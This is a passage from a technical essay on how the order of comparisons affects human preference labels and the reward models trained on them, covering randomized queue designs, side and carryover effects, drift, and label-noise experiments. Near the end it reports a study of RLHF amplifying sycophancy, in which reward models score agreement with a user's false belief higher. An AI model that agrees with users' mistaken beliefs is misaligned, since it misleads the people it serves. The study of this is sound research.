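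In the third design, comparisons arrive in batches, and the software shuffles the order only within each batch. This design is common in projects that train successive versions of a model.

| Quantity | One shared order | Independent random orders | Random order within batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position curve | No | Yes | Within a batch, but not across batches |
| Average effect of a predecessor class | No | Yes | Yes, for the mix of comparisons in each batch |
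| Side effect, if sides are random | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each batch |
| A pair's order-averaged preference | No, only its preference after one history | Yes, given enough labels for that pair | Yes, but only for the period of its batch |

### Batches, calendar time and model version

Suppose the March batch contains responses from version 1 of a model, and the April batch contains responses from version 2. Annotators choose the longer response 55% of the time in March and 62% in April, a rise of about 0.3 in log-odds. Annotators may have come to prefer longer answers, or the extra length in version 2's responses may be more useful. Either change could explain the whole rise, and so could a mixture of the two. Calendar time and model version are aliased, and random order within the batches doesn't help, because no version 2 responses appear in March. New guidelines or annotators introduced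 with the April batch would add further possible explanations.

Repeating some of the March comparisons in April would separate the effect of time from the effect of version. If the log-odds of choosing the longer response rise by 0.1 on those repeats, then time accounts for 0.1 of the increase and the new responses for 0.2. This assumes that the annotators' taste changed equally for old and new responses, and that they aren't repeating choices they remember from March.

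Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, explains that analysts can combine two sets of paired comparisons only if at least one object appears in both. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls a design connected if it can't be split into two groups of items with no comparisons between them. If annotators compare version 1 responses only with each other, and do the same for version 2, the design is not connected and the labels don't show which version is better. A reward model will still score both versions because it predicts scores from the text, but the gap between their scores then depends on how the model generalizes, and no annotator has checked that gap.

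The jump in "annoying" labels in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* shows that several possible causes can coincide at a batch boundary. The annotators labeled the second batch on a different day, after the researchers had analyzed the first, so the researchers considered whether knowing the results had influenced the later labels. They note that drift should affect all groups of items alike when the order is random, which makes comparisons between groups safer than absolute rates. In one such comparison, the difference between groups did not change significantly from batch to batch for either annotator.

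### What independent random orders cannot show

Even the best of these designs can't identify what an annotator would choose in isolation, because only the first label in each queue has no predecessor. An analyst could use these first labels alone, like the first period of a crossover trial, but a project with 50 annotators and 10,000 labels has only 50 of them, all from people who have not yet settled into the task. Once annotators are practiced, every label they give follows another, and a long break would change how rested they are as well as what they remember. A preference independent of context may not even exist. If people construct preferences from whatever is salient, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, then the instructions and whatever happened to the annotator that morning are also context for the first label.

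For a similar reason, carryover that is the same after every comparison is not identifiable. Suppose that judging any pair lowers the annotator's preference for long answers in the next pair by 0.3 in log-odds. Every label from slot 2 onward then has this shift. In the model above, subtracting 0.3 from every κ gives the same predicted choices as subtracting 0.3 from the position curve after slot 1. Random orders identify only differences in carryover between predecessors, such as how much more a sensitive comparison shifts the next choice than an ordinary one does.

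The position curve also shows only the net effect of practice and fatigue. If practice raises attention by 25% over the session and fatigue lowers it by 20%, the two cancel, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A flat curve could therefore mean that neither effect exists or that both are large. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) cites a survey experiment by Bansak and colleagues that gave each person up to 30 choices, instead of the usual 5 to 10, and found that the results held up. This suggests that the net effect over 30 choices is small, but it doesn't show that nobody got tired. Separating fatigue from practice requires another source of variation, such as breaks at random times, and an assumption about what a break does, for example that it removes fatigue but preserves the gains from practice.

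Random orders also cannot reveal the carryover in one particular label. If comparison 812 gets a single label, from an annotator who has just finished comparison 95, that label reflects the two responses, the carryover and chance. Enlarging the project does not separate these influences, because each new label belongs to a new comparison. The analyst could adjust the label by the average effect of similar predecessors, but the actual effect on this annotator may have been zero or in the opposite direction.

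Preference data also can't reveal a shift that moves both responses equally, because it cancels in every comparison. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all, and that finding a zero point takes further experiments or assumptions. This matters if a team wants to know whether either response was good enough to show a user.

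### Random sides and the order term

The Bradley–Terry model can include the side effect as one extra term. If δ is the lean toward the left, then for a left response L and a right response R,

$$\text{log-odds of choosing } L = r_L - r_R + \delta$$

This is Davidson and Beaver's multiplicative order factor from the first section, on the log scale. Bradley compares it with an earlier model by Beaver and Gokhale that adds to the strength instead. He prefers multiplication, partly because the additive model has to cap the size of the order effect. Multiplication also keeps the choice dependent only on the ratio of the two strengths.

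Randomizing the sides lets the analyst separate δ from the score difference. In the first section's example of a lean, the log-odds of choosing A were 1.2 with A on the left and 0.4 with A on the right. Their average, 0.8, is A's score advantage, and half of their difference, 0.4, is the lean toward the left. If A had always been on the left, the analyst would have seen only the 1.2. The lean would look like an improvement in the model if the software always put the new model's response on the left.

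Software for fitting this model is widely available. BradleyTerry2's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes an example that estimates home advantage among seven baseball teams. The estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.13, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Including home advantage in the model widened every team's estimated lead over the weakest team by 2% to 3%, because leaving out a side effect shrinks score differences.

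With random sides, two equally good responses each win exactly half the time, however strong a constant lean is. When one response is better, the lean doesn't cancel completely. In the example, A wins an average of 68% of the time across the two sides, slightly less than the 69% it would win without the lean. Bradley notes that, in both models, showing each pair equally often in both orders doesn't exactly balance out the order effect. Randomizing sides also doesn't remove the lean from individual labels.

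A single δ may be wrong if the order effect varies. For example, annotators might skim the second response only when both are long, which would make the order effect larger for long pairs than for short ones. Bradley suggests testing whether the order effect is the same for every pair, which requires several labels for each pair in each order. A project with one label per pair can at most estimate a separate order effect for each class of comparison or each annotator.

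Comparing choices across sides also isn't enough to measure attention. For the inattentive annotator from the first section, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.8 on the left and 0 on the right, so the lean is 0.4 and A's apparent advantage is also 0.4. The true advantage could be 0.4, judged with full attention, or 0.8, judged with half. Random order helps because it makes the comparisons in early and late slots similar. If the apparent advantages are half as large late in the queue, for both close and clear pairs, attention has probably halved since the start, though its starting level remains unknown.

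### Carryover of a side and carryover of content

An earlier comparison can make an annotator favor one side, or it can change what the annotator values in a response. Randomizing the sides separately for each comparison makes it possible to distinguish these two kinds of carryover. The side where the previous comparison's better response appeared is then independent of that response's content and of where the current responses appear.

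Suppose that A's usual log-odds of winning are 0.8, and that A is much longer than B. After a pair of padded essays, annotators care less for length, and A's log-odds fall by 0.6. Suppose also that annotators tend to alternate. If the stronger response in the previous comparison was on the left, they now lean to the right by 0.2, and if it was on the right, they lean to the left by 0.2. The analyst should decide which response is stronger without using the annotator's own label, for example with an existing reward model. A then wins as follows:

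| Previous comparison | A on the same side as the previous stronger response | A on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% (log-odds 0.6) | 73% (log-odds 1.0) |
| Padded essays | 50% (log-odds 0.0) | 60% (log-odds 0.4) |

The difference between the rows is −0.6 in both columns, which is the carryover of content. The difference between the columns is 0.4 in both rows, twice the carried-over lean. A constant lean to the left would not change these results, as long as the analyst averages the log-odds for A when it is on the left and when it is on the right.

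If the stronger response were always on the left, only the first column would exist. A's log-odds after an ordinary comparison would then be 0.6, and the analyst couldn't tell that alternation had reduced them from 0.8. The analyst can still measure side carryover when annotators share an order, as long as each annotator's sides are random. Everyone sees the same previous comparison, but half see its stronger response on the left and half on the right.

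The columns measure the effect of the previous layout, which is smaller than the effect of the previous choice because annotators don't always choose the stronger response. If they choose it 75% of the time, and the layout matters only through the choice, the lean that follows a choice is about twice the lean that follows a layout. All of these calculations require a dataset that records which side each response appeared on.

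### The carryover check in conjoint experiments

Survey researchers have a similar problem in conjoint experiments, where respondents make several choices between pairs of profiles with randomly drawn attributes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, asked Americans to act as immigration officials and choose between two applicants in each of five pairs. Their analysis assumes that a respondent would make the same choice between two profiles in any of the five tasks, whatever the other tasks contained. It also assumes that the order of the profiles within a pair doesn't affect the choice.

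To check the first assumption, they estimate the effect of each attribute separately for each task. Overall, applicants who used an interpreter were 16 percentage points less likely to win than applicants who spoke fluent English. In the individual tasks, the gap ranged from 13 to 19 points. The effects of language did not differ significantly across the five tasks (p ≈ 0.52).

A labeling team could do the same by comparing, for example, the preference for longer responses in different parts of the queue. This check can detect a change with position but can miss carryover. Suppose that seeing two fluent applicants makes language matter less in the next choice, and seeing two who need interpreters makes it matter more. Because software draws the profiles at random, these shifts could cancel out in every task after the first, leaving the average effect of language the same throughout. Stable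 average effects therefore don't rule out influence from earlier tasks.

If the check fails, Hainmueller and colleagues advise using only each respondent's first task. With five tasks, this discards 80% of the data and makes standard errors a little more than twice as large. With 200 comparisons per annotator, it would discard 99.5% and make them about 14 times as large, so it isn't realistic for labeling.

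*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* offers a more direct test of whether earlier profiles influence later choices. The researchers take only the choices from even-numbered tasks and fit a model in which the attributes in the preceding task can change how much the current attributes matter. For example, respondents who feel they relied too heavily on profession in one task might give more weight to country of origin in the next. The test statistic is the combined size of these interactions. The researchers recalculate it many times, each time replacing the earlier profiles with new random ones and keeping the choices fixed. If the real profiles give a larger value than almost all of the replacements, the earlier profiles probably influenced the choices. The p-value is valid even if the model is wrong, because it relies only on the known randomization.

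The test needs a small change for a shuffled queue, where each comparison appears once. The analyst can keep the even-numbered slots as they are and reshuffle each annotator's odd-numbered comparisons among the odd-numbered slots. If those comparisons have no effect on later labels, every such arrangement was equally likely given the labels in the even slots. Fatigue or drift can't cause a false positive, since each label stays in its slot. The test uses only half of the labels, and it shows whether earlier comparisons affect later labels without estimating how much.

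## Estimating carryover without mistaking habit or drift for it

A lagged regression like the one Mathur and colleagues used measures how strongly earlier comparisons affect later labels by predicting each label from the one before it. But both labels come from the same annotator, usually minutes apart, so anything about the annotator that lasts from one slot to the next will make the labels similar, even if the first had no influence on the second.

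### Habits, short sequences and drift

Economists face the same problem with employment records. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Having a job may make it easier to keep one, which economists call state dependence. Or some people may be keener to work every year. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* credits James Heckman with stressing the difference between true state dependence and the spurious kind created by stable differences between people. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) analyzes whether people worked more than 1,000 hours in a year. Its estimate of state dependence is about twice as large when the model ignores these stable differences.

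Stable habits do the same in labeling. Suppose half of the annotators choose the left response 70% of the time, the other half choose it 30% of the time, and no choice affects the next. In the pooled data, a left choice follows another left choice 58% of the time and follows a right choice 42% of the time. The previous label predicts the next one because it indicates which kind of annotator gave it.

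The usual remedy is a fixed effect, a separate term for each annotator's overall tendency, but it overcorrects in short sequences. If an annotator labels at random and five of ten labels are left, the chance that the next label is left is 4/9 (44%) after a left label and 5/9 (56%) after a right one. Compared with their own average, the annotator seems to alternate. The gap is 1/(n − 1) for a sequence of n labels, so it is 20 percentage points for six loan files but half a point for 200 comparisons. Adding more annotators doesn't shrink it. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that long sequences do, because they let analysts estimate each person's tendency consistently. Analysts can also leave the current label out when calculating the annotator's tendency, as Mathur and colleagues did.

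Neither solution deals with drift. Suppose that all pairs are evenly matched and that an annotator's lean alternates every 50 comparisons between 0.8 toward the left and 0.8 toward the right. The annotator chooses left 69% of the time in one stretch and 31% in the next. Over the whole queue, half of the choices are left, so there is no habit to adjust for. Yet 57% of labels repeat the previous one, since 0.69² + 0.31² is 0.57. A drifting taste for long answers would have the same effect on labels coded as "longer" or "shorter".

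Drift can also hide real carryover. If the same annotator leans 0.3 away from whichever side they chose last, the repetition rate falls from 57% to 50%, the same rate an annotator with no drift and no carryover would produce.

Habits and drift both push the lag coefficient upward. In slides on their study of judges, loan officers and umpires, Chen and colleagues point out that this bias runs opposite to the alternation they found. A negative coefficient from a long sequence is therefore better evidence of carryover than a positive one.

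### Drift that looks like choice history

Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated this problem for experiments in which an animal or a person repeatedly chooses left or right. Their simulated agent compared each stimulus with a criterion that drifted slowly at random. It did not learn from its choices, but over 40,000 trials it appeared to repeat them. This apparent tendency was stronger after errors than after correct answers because errors are more common when the criterion has drifted far to one side, and it is usually still there on the next trial.

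Two research groups proposed a correction in 2020. They reasoned that a choice can't influence the one before it, so any apparent backward influence must come from drift and can be subtracted from the forward influence. This works if drift is the only source of dependence. But if people tend to repeat their choices, each choice will also resemble the one before it, and the correction removes the real effect too. Gupta and Brody simulated an agent that always leaned toward its last choice, right or wrong. After the correction, the agent appeared to repeat its correct choices and switch away from its wrong ones.

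The correction also hid differences between animals. In data from 19 rats, with about 50,000 trials each, the rats differed in how they responded to success and failure, but after the correction they all seemed to repeat rewarded choices and switch after unrewarded ones to about the same degree. The method would be even less useful for labels. Annotators don't learn whether they were right, so the analyst can't split their choices by outcome. Without that split, the subtraction would leave roughly zero whatever the annotator had done, because a string of labels has the same number of matching neighbors read forward or backward.

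Gupta and Brody recommend modeling the drift as a random walk and estimating it together with the effect of past choices. In their simulations, this recovered the true effect reasonably well from as few as 1,000 trials, unless the drift was very noisy. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to about 500 trials per person by pooling information across participants. It also estimates how persistent the drift is, which Gupta and Brody had fixed in advance.

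These models are the best option for existing data whose order nobody randomized. They still depend on the drift having the assumed form. Collecting 500 trials also takes two and a half days at 200 comparisons a day. The experimenters knew how strong each stimulus was, whereas a labeling team has to estimate how far apart two responses are.

Ratings of confidence or preference strength may be especially vulnerable to carryover. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* (Benwell, Beyer and colleagues, 2023), 37 people judged the tilt of a striped patch 416 times and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Both tilt judgments and confidence ratings leaned toward the previous response of the same kind, and the effect was stronger for confidence. But the study measured this by splitting trials according to the previous response, which has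 the same weakness as a lagged regression. A participant who gradually gave the top rating more often would produce the same result.

### Opposite effects of a choice and its evidence

Even without drift, the previous label accounts for only part of the carryover from the previous comparison. Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020), in *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, separated the influence of a choice from that of the evidence for it. On each trial, participants saw two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, said whether the second moved more or less coherently than the first, and rated their confidence. The difference in coherence had six levels of strength in each direction, and every difference followed every other equally often. The researchers analyzed 1,440 trials from each of 34 people.

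Participants repeated their previous answer 50.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance, but a regression found two opposing effects. The previous choice raised the log-odds of making the same choice again by 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.35), and the estimate was positive for 31 of the 34 people. The previous evidence lowered the log-odds of a choice in its direction by 0.04, plus 0.23 for each unit of strength on a scale from 0 to 3. Participants were also more likely to repeat choices they had made quickly or confidently.

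The model included differences between participants but not drift, so drift may account for part of the 0.25. A wrong answer on an easy trial, unlike a right one, strongly suggests that the person was leaning toward that answer at the time. So in a regression that includes both the previous choice and the previous evidence, drift would appear as a pull toward the choice and a push away from the evidence.

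Drift can't explain the whole pattern, though. After the strongest evidence, the estimated push away from that evidence is about 0.73. Participants answered 98.8% of those trials correctly, so choice and evidence almost always pointed the same way, and the net effect was about 0.48 away from both. On an ambiguous next trial, that would reduce the chance of repeating the previous choice to about 38%. Because the experimenters assigned the evidence without regard to anyone's drift, drift alone could at most have made the two effects cancel. The estimate of an easy trial's overall effect is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate of how much comes from choice and how much from evidence.

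This experiment also shows why an analyst can't easily fix the lagged regression with an instrument, which is a variable that affects the current label only by changing the previous one. The quality of the previous responses largely determines the previous label, and the annotator can't alter it, but it may also affect the current label directly. The equivalent in the dot experiment is the previous evidence, which did affect the next answer directly. Strong evidence for "more coherent" raised the previous "more" answers from about 1% to 99% and lowered the next ones from about 62% to 38%. An analyst who used the evidence as an instrument would conclude that answering "more" makes people 24 points less likely to answer "more" again, although the regression found that the choice itself had the opposite effect.

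The quality of previous responses could directly affect labeling too. For example, invented facts in one response could make the annotator check the next pair for errors. Chen and colleagues point out that the gambler's fallacy might itself produce a contrast effect by changing how good the next case looks.

A different experiment suggests that carryover need not be tied to the side of the screen. In the first part of *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* (Braun, Urai and Donner, 2018), six people judged whether dots moved up or down, and the button for each answer switched between the left and right hand at random. They tended to repeat the judgment but not the hand movement. Six people provide limited evidence, but an analysis of labels should allow for carryover of the judgment itself as well as of the side.

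### Regressing on what the software assigned

The solution is to replace the previous label with features of the previous comparison that the team fixed before labeling began, such as its class and the side on which its stronger response appeared. If the software randomizes order and sides, these features are unrelated to the annotator's habits and drift, except by chance. Their coefficients then measure the total effect of one kind of previous comparison instead of another, whether it works through the label, the content or both. That is also the effect a team can control when it designs a queue.

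A full model for annotator i in slot t, with response L on the left and R on the right, is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{log-odds of choosing } L ={}& \beta\,(r_L-r_R)+\delta+u_i+g(t)+\lambda z\\ &+\big[\theta+v_i+h(t)+\kappa_k\big]\,(f_L-f_R)\end{aligned}$$

The first line contains the score difference and every term that favors one side. The second contains every term that changes the weight of a feature f, such as length in hundreds of words.

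| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β(r_L − r_R) | Score difference, times how closely annotators follow it |
| δ + u_i | Average lean toward the left, plus annotator i's own |
| g(t) | Change in that lean along the queue |
| λz | Carryover of side; z is 1 if the previous comparison's stronger response was on the left and −1 if it was on the right |
| θ + v_i | Extra weight on the feature, on average and for annotator i |
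| h(t) | Change in that weight along the queue |
| κ_k | Carryover of content from a predecessor of class k |

Random orders identify only differences in carryover between classes, so the analyst sets κ to zero for one class, such as ordinary comparisons. Suppose κ is −0.3 after a pair of padded essays. If the next pair is evenly matched except that its left response is 200 words longer, annotators will choose that response 35% of the time instead of 50%. The analyst can also let β differ by predecessor class to look for carryover in attention.

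The scores can come from an existing reward model. If they are wrong for some pairs, the estimates become noisier, but the errors won't favor any predecessor class because the order of comparisons was randomized. The annotator terms matter less than in a lagged regression, since they mainly improve precision. Treating them as draws from a common distribution avoids estimating hundreds of values from short sequences. Drift that the model leaves out won't create false carryover, but it can make real effects look smaller. Vloeberghs and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring a wandering criterion makes analysts underestimate how strongly people respond to the stimulus, and the carryover coefficients would shrink for the same reason.

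Before using the model, the team can test it on its actual queues with simulated annotators who have drift and habits but no carryover. Braun and colleagues ran a similar test for their second experiment, in which the direction of motion repeated in 80%, 50% or 20% of trials. Their 22 participants shifted toward repeating or alternating to match. To check whether the stimulus pattern alone could have produced this result, the researchers generated choices from synthetic observers who had no memory and saw the same sequences. The analysis correctly found no effect of history.

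### The next comparison as a placebo

Annotators can't see the next comparison, so the analyst can use it for a placebo test by adding its class and layout to the model in the same form as the previous comparison's. The coefficients on these added terms should differ from zero only by chance.

If the next comparison predicts the current label, something is wrong with the data or the analysis. A logging error may have shifted labels by one row, or annotators may have used a back button to revise earlier answers. The software may also have chosen the next comparison in response to the current label, as active learning systems do to find the most informative one. In that case, the estimates for previous comparisons are unreliable too.

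The placebo test resembles the correction that Gupta and Brody criticized, but it uses an assigned feature of the next comparison instead of the next choice. Real carryover makes a choice similar to both the one before it and the one after it, but it can't affect which comparison a random shuffle puts next. The analyst shouldn't subtract the placebo estimate from the carryover estimate, because in a sound design the placebo estimate contains only noise.

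The placebo estimate is about as precise as the carryover estimate, so passing the test with few labels means little. Repeating the test for the comparisons two, three, four and five slots ahead gives more information. If these estimates vary much more than their standard errors imply, the standard errors are too small, and so is the carryover estimate's standard error.

### What hidden repeats measure

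The regression compares judgments of different pairs of responses, whereas a hidden repeat compares an annotator's two judgments of the same pair. The responses and the annotator's stable tastes are the same both times, so any difference between the judgments comes from the annotator's current standard, what they have just read, whether they remember the item, or chance.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, published in October 2026, shows how to set this up. In each of two batches, the software took 40 items from early in an annotator's order and showed them again later under new identifiers, mixed in with new items. Each of the two annotators saw 80 repeats, and the researchers excluded the second labels when calculating rates.

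Both annotators usually gave the same label again, but consistency alone doesn't measure drift. If an annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the better response each time, two independent judgments will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The direction of the changes is more informative. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Neither difference was significant.

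These numbers are too small to rule out much. For the first annotator, the net change is −1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +5, when only about 10% of items were annoying to begin with. The second annotator had only two changes, and the test needs at least six to reach significance, even if all are in the same direction. Items were repeated only within a batch, so the repeats could not detect the rise in the second annotator's rate between batches. The first annotator reported becoming more irritated as the work went on, which neither the repeats nor the overall rate showed.

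When a preference queue repeats a comparison, the software should redraw which side each response appears on and which item comes before it. The analyst can then count how often the choice moved toward the longer or more cautious response, and check whether that depends on the preceding item. Varying the gap between the two showings helps separate drift from chance. Disagreement that is as common after 20 slots as after 150 is probably noise, while drift should make disagreement more common as the gap grows.

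### How many labels it takes

The October 2026 study also tested carryover directly, by checking whether annotators were more likely to find items annoying if they were among the five that followed each of six particularly blatant examples of the habit. One annotator found 9% of these items annoying, compared with 11% of other items. The other annotator's rates were 5% and 9%. With at most 30 labels per annotator following the examples, the test would usually have missed even a doubling of the rate.

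For preference labels, suppose that a team wants to know whether one class of predecessor changes the choice of the longer response by 3 percentage points, from 50% to 53%, compared with another class. With a test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the change, each class needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}360$$

independent labels. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice at 50%. Detecting a change of 1 point would take nine times as many. A project with 10,000 labels and four equal classes has 2,500 per class, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. If one class makes up only 5% of the queue, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between that class and the rest is more than 6 points.

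Strong alternation would be much easier to find. The event-ordering data implied a lean of about 0.28 away from the last choice. If annotators choose the stronger response 75% of the time, the lean away from the side of the previous stronger response is about half that. In evenly matched pairs, this produces a 7-point difference between the two layouts, which takes about 800 labels per layout to detect. Many existing projects could run this test if they randomized the sides and kept the order.

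These figures assume independent labels. If all annotators share one order, every label for a comparison has the same predecessor. With 15 labels per comparison and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 5.2, to about 22,700 per class. Giving each annotator a separate random order avoids this.

Dependence along the queue matters less if the order is random. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied measurements of successive turns in conversations between people and chatbots. When both a predictor and a label resemble their own previous values, n observations are worth only about

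$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent ones, where the two ρ's are the correlations of each series with its own previous value. In Schessl's example, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.33, 200 observations are worth about 117, and a p-value of 0.034 becomes 0.11. A queue sorted into long blocks by topic could have a predictor like that, and would then need about 7,500 labels per class. In a shuffled queue, the predecessor's class is almost unrelated to the one before it, so the product is near zero and almost nothing is lost.

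Carryover may be strong in some annotators and absent in others, so the estimate also depends on who took part. If the effect varies across annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, a study with 50 annotators needs about 7,700 labels per class rather than 4,360. The analyst can include this variation in the standard error by resampling whole annotators instead of single labels. Longer queues can't reduce the error from differences between annotators, so beyond a certain point the team gains more precision by recruiting more of them.

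## What order effects do to a reward model and how labels can be corrected

After a team estimates how much one kind of comparison shifts the next choice, it has to decide whether the shift matters. A shift that helps and hurts a response equally often acts as noise in reward model training, but if the shift depends on a feature or a topic, the model learns it.

### Noise that shrinks score differences

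Suppose that A's score is 1 higher than B's, and that what annotators saw earlier raises the log-odds of choosing A by 1 for half of them and lowers it by 1 for the other half. A lean toward one side that carries over from earlier comparisons has this effect when software randomizes which side A appears on. The first half choose A 88% of the time and the second half 50%, for an average of 69.0%. The model fits the average, so it estimates the difference in scores as ln(0.690/0.310), or 0.80, instead of 1. The estimate is too low because the shifts are equal in log-odds but not in percentage points. The upward shift adds 15 points to A's usual 73%, while the downward shift subtracts 23.

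The table shows the same calculation for shifts of other sizes. The last column gives the share of labels that, if reversed at random, would do the same damage to this pair.

| Shift in each direction | A's average win rate | Fitted difference | Equivalent share of reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.28 | 72.8% | 0.98 | 0.8% |
| 0.4 | 72.4% | 0.96 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 0.80 | 9% |
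| 2 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 26% |

The lean implied by the event-ordering data was about 0.28, which would shrink the difference by only 2%. Noise also makes each label less informative, so to measure the difference with the same relative precision, a team would need about 3% more labels if the shifts were 0.28 and 43% more if they were 1.

If every score difference shrinks by the same proportion, the reward model still ranks responses correctly. The effect on policy training, the stage that adjusts the language model toward higher scores, is the same as using a smaller reward scale, and developers already tune how strongly the reward influences training. Uneven shrinkage is worse. If order affects judgments of long essays more than short answers, the score gaps between essays will be too small, and policy training will improve essays less than it should.

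### Bias that more labels do not remove

Suppose that after comparing two padded essays, an annotator counts every extra hundred words for 0.3 less in the next comparison. If the team sorts the queue by topic, almost every pair of essays follows another pair of essays. The reward model then learns to score a response with 200 extra words 0.6 too low, but only on essay prompts. If the team shuffles the queue and a tenth of the comparisons involve padded essays, the error falls to about 0.06 and applies to every topic. Shuffling doesn't remove the bias, and collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of the biased value more precise.

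Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a bias of this kind from the labels to the trained language model. They suppose that a fraction f of annotations come from people in a shifted state, such as sustained distress, which raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average preference in the data is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If the state affects a fifth of annotations and shifts them by 15 percentage points, a pair that should split evenly comes out at 53%. The fitted reward difference moves from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions leaves the bias fδ unchanged and may not add much precision. If annotators work in groups of 200 and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

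These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that no one has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems. The 0.12 also depends on the starting preference, because their model adds the shift to the probability. The same three-point shift from 90% to 93% would move the fitted difference by 0.39.

### From the reward to the language model

Policy training can magnify a small error in the reward. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. At the ideal optimum, an error of Δr in the score difference between two responses multiplies the odds of producing one rather than the other by

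$$e^{\Delta r / c}$$

where c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 30% of a model's responses would otherwise open by validating the user's feelings, and that each such response gets an undeserved 0.12. With c at 1, the share rises to 33%. With c at 0.1, it rises to 59%. However, a weak penalty magnifies real differences too. At 0.1, a true advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the bias mainly decides between responses that would otherwise score about the same.

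Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when a feature becomes more common. Their subject is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks. When optimization is weak, the change in the feature's frequency is approximately

$$\frac{1}{c}\; q(1-q)\;\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

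where q is the share of the original model's responses that have the feature, and the bracket is the gap in average reward between responses with and without it. A biased reward therefore has little effect at first on something the model almost never does. Under strong optimization, a few responses with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on prompts in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Larger samples led to more agreement on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and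 to less agreement on the others. This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward changes behavior, but it doesn't show that annotators caused the tilt, let alone that the order of their work did.

### Experiments with altered labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether a change in how people label affects the model trained on the labels. They randomly assigned each of 917 crowd workers to one of five screen layouts for the tweet-labeling task that Beck and colleagues later studied for order effects. One layout showed the questions about hate speech and offensive language on the same screen, and two showed them on successive screens. In the other two, workers answered one question for all their tweets and then went through the tweets again to answer the other.

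Depending on the layout, annotators marked between 26.8% and 33.5% of tweets as hate speech and between 51.6% and 59.0% as offensive. In the layouts with two passes, each question got fewer "yes" answers when it came second. The share fell from 33.5% to 31.8% for hate speech and from 59.0% to 54.4% for offensive language.

The researchers then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. On a common test set, average accuracy across the two classes ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The trained models agreed with each other more than the labels did. For hate speech, chance-corrected agreement between layouts was 0.48 to 0.60 for the annotators' majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions, so much of the disagreement between labels was noise that training averaged out. Some of the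 remaining disagreement would appear even between two models trained on the same labels. The study is weak evidence about the size of any effect on modern reward models, because BERT is old and the workers judged single tweets.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% to 50% of 160,800 training comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On unaltered test pairs, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the training labels were reversed for the smaller model and when 32.6% were reversed for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where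 the labels contain no information.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of what Wu treats as a failure that standard checks miss. Reversing 16.3% of labels at random shrinks a true reward difference of 3 to a fitted difference of 1.4 without changing which response is ahead. The smaller gap correctly reflects less reliable labels. The 4.5-point loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks, because the model trained on the original labels was only about 17 points above chance and so lost about a quarter of that margin.

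Other results suggest that label noise causes more than shrinkage. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preferred response in 20% of test pairs, and the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Noise unrelated to length can apparently make a reward model rely more on length.

Which labels Wu reversed also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest gaps. If it holds, this result is a problem for labeling queues, because order mostly changes close decisions. But it is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, in which reversing the labels of evenly matched pairs makes no difference on average. The result may depend on how well the measured gaps identified close pairs, and it needs replication.

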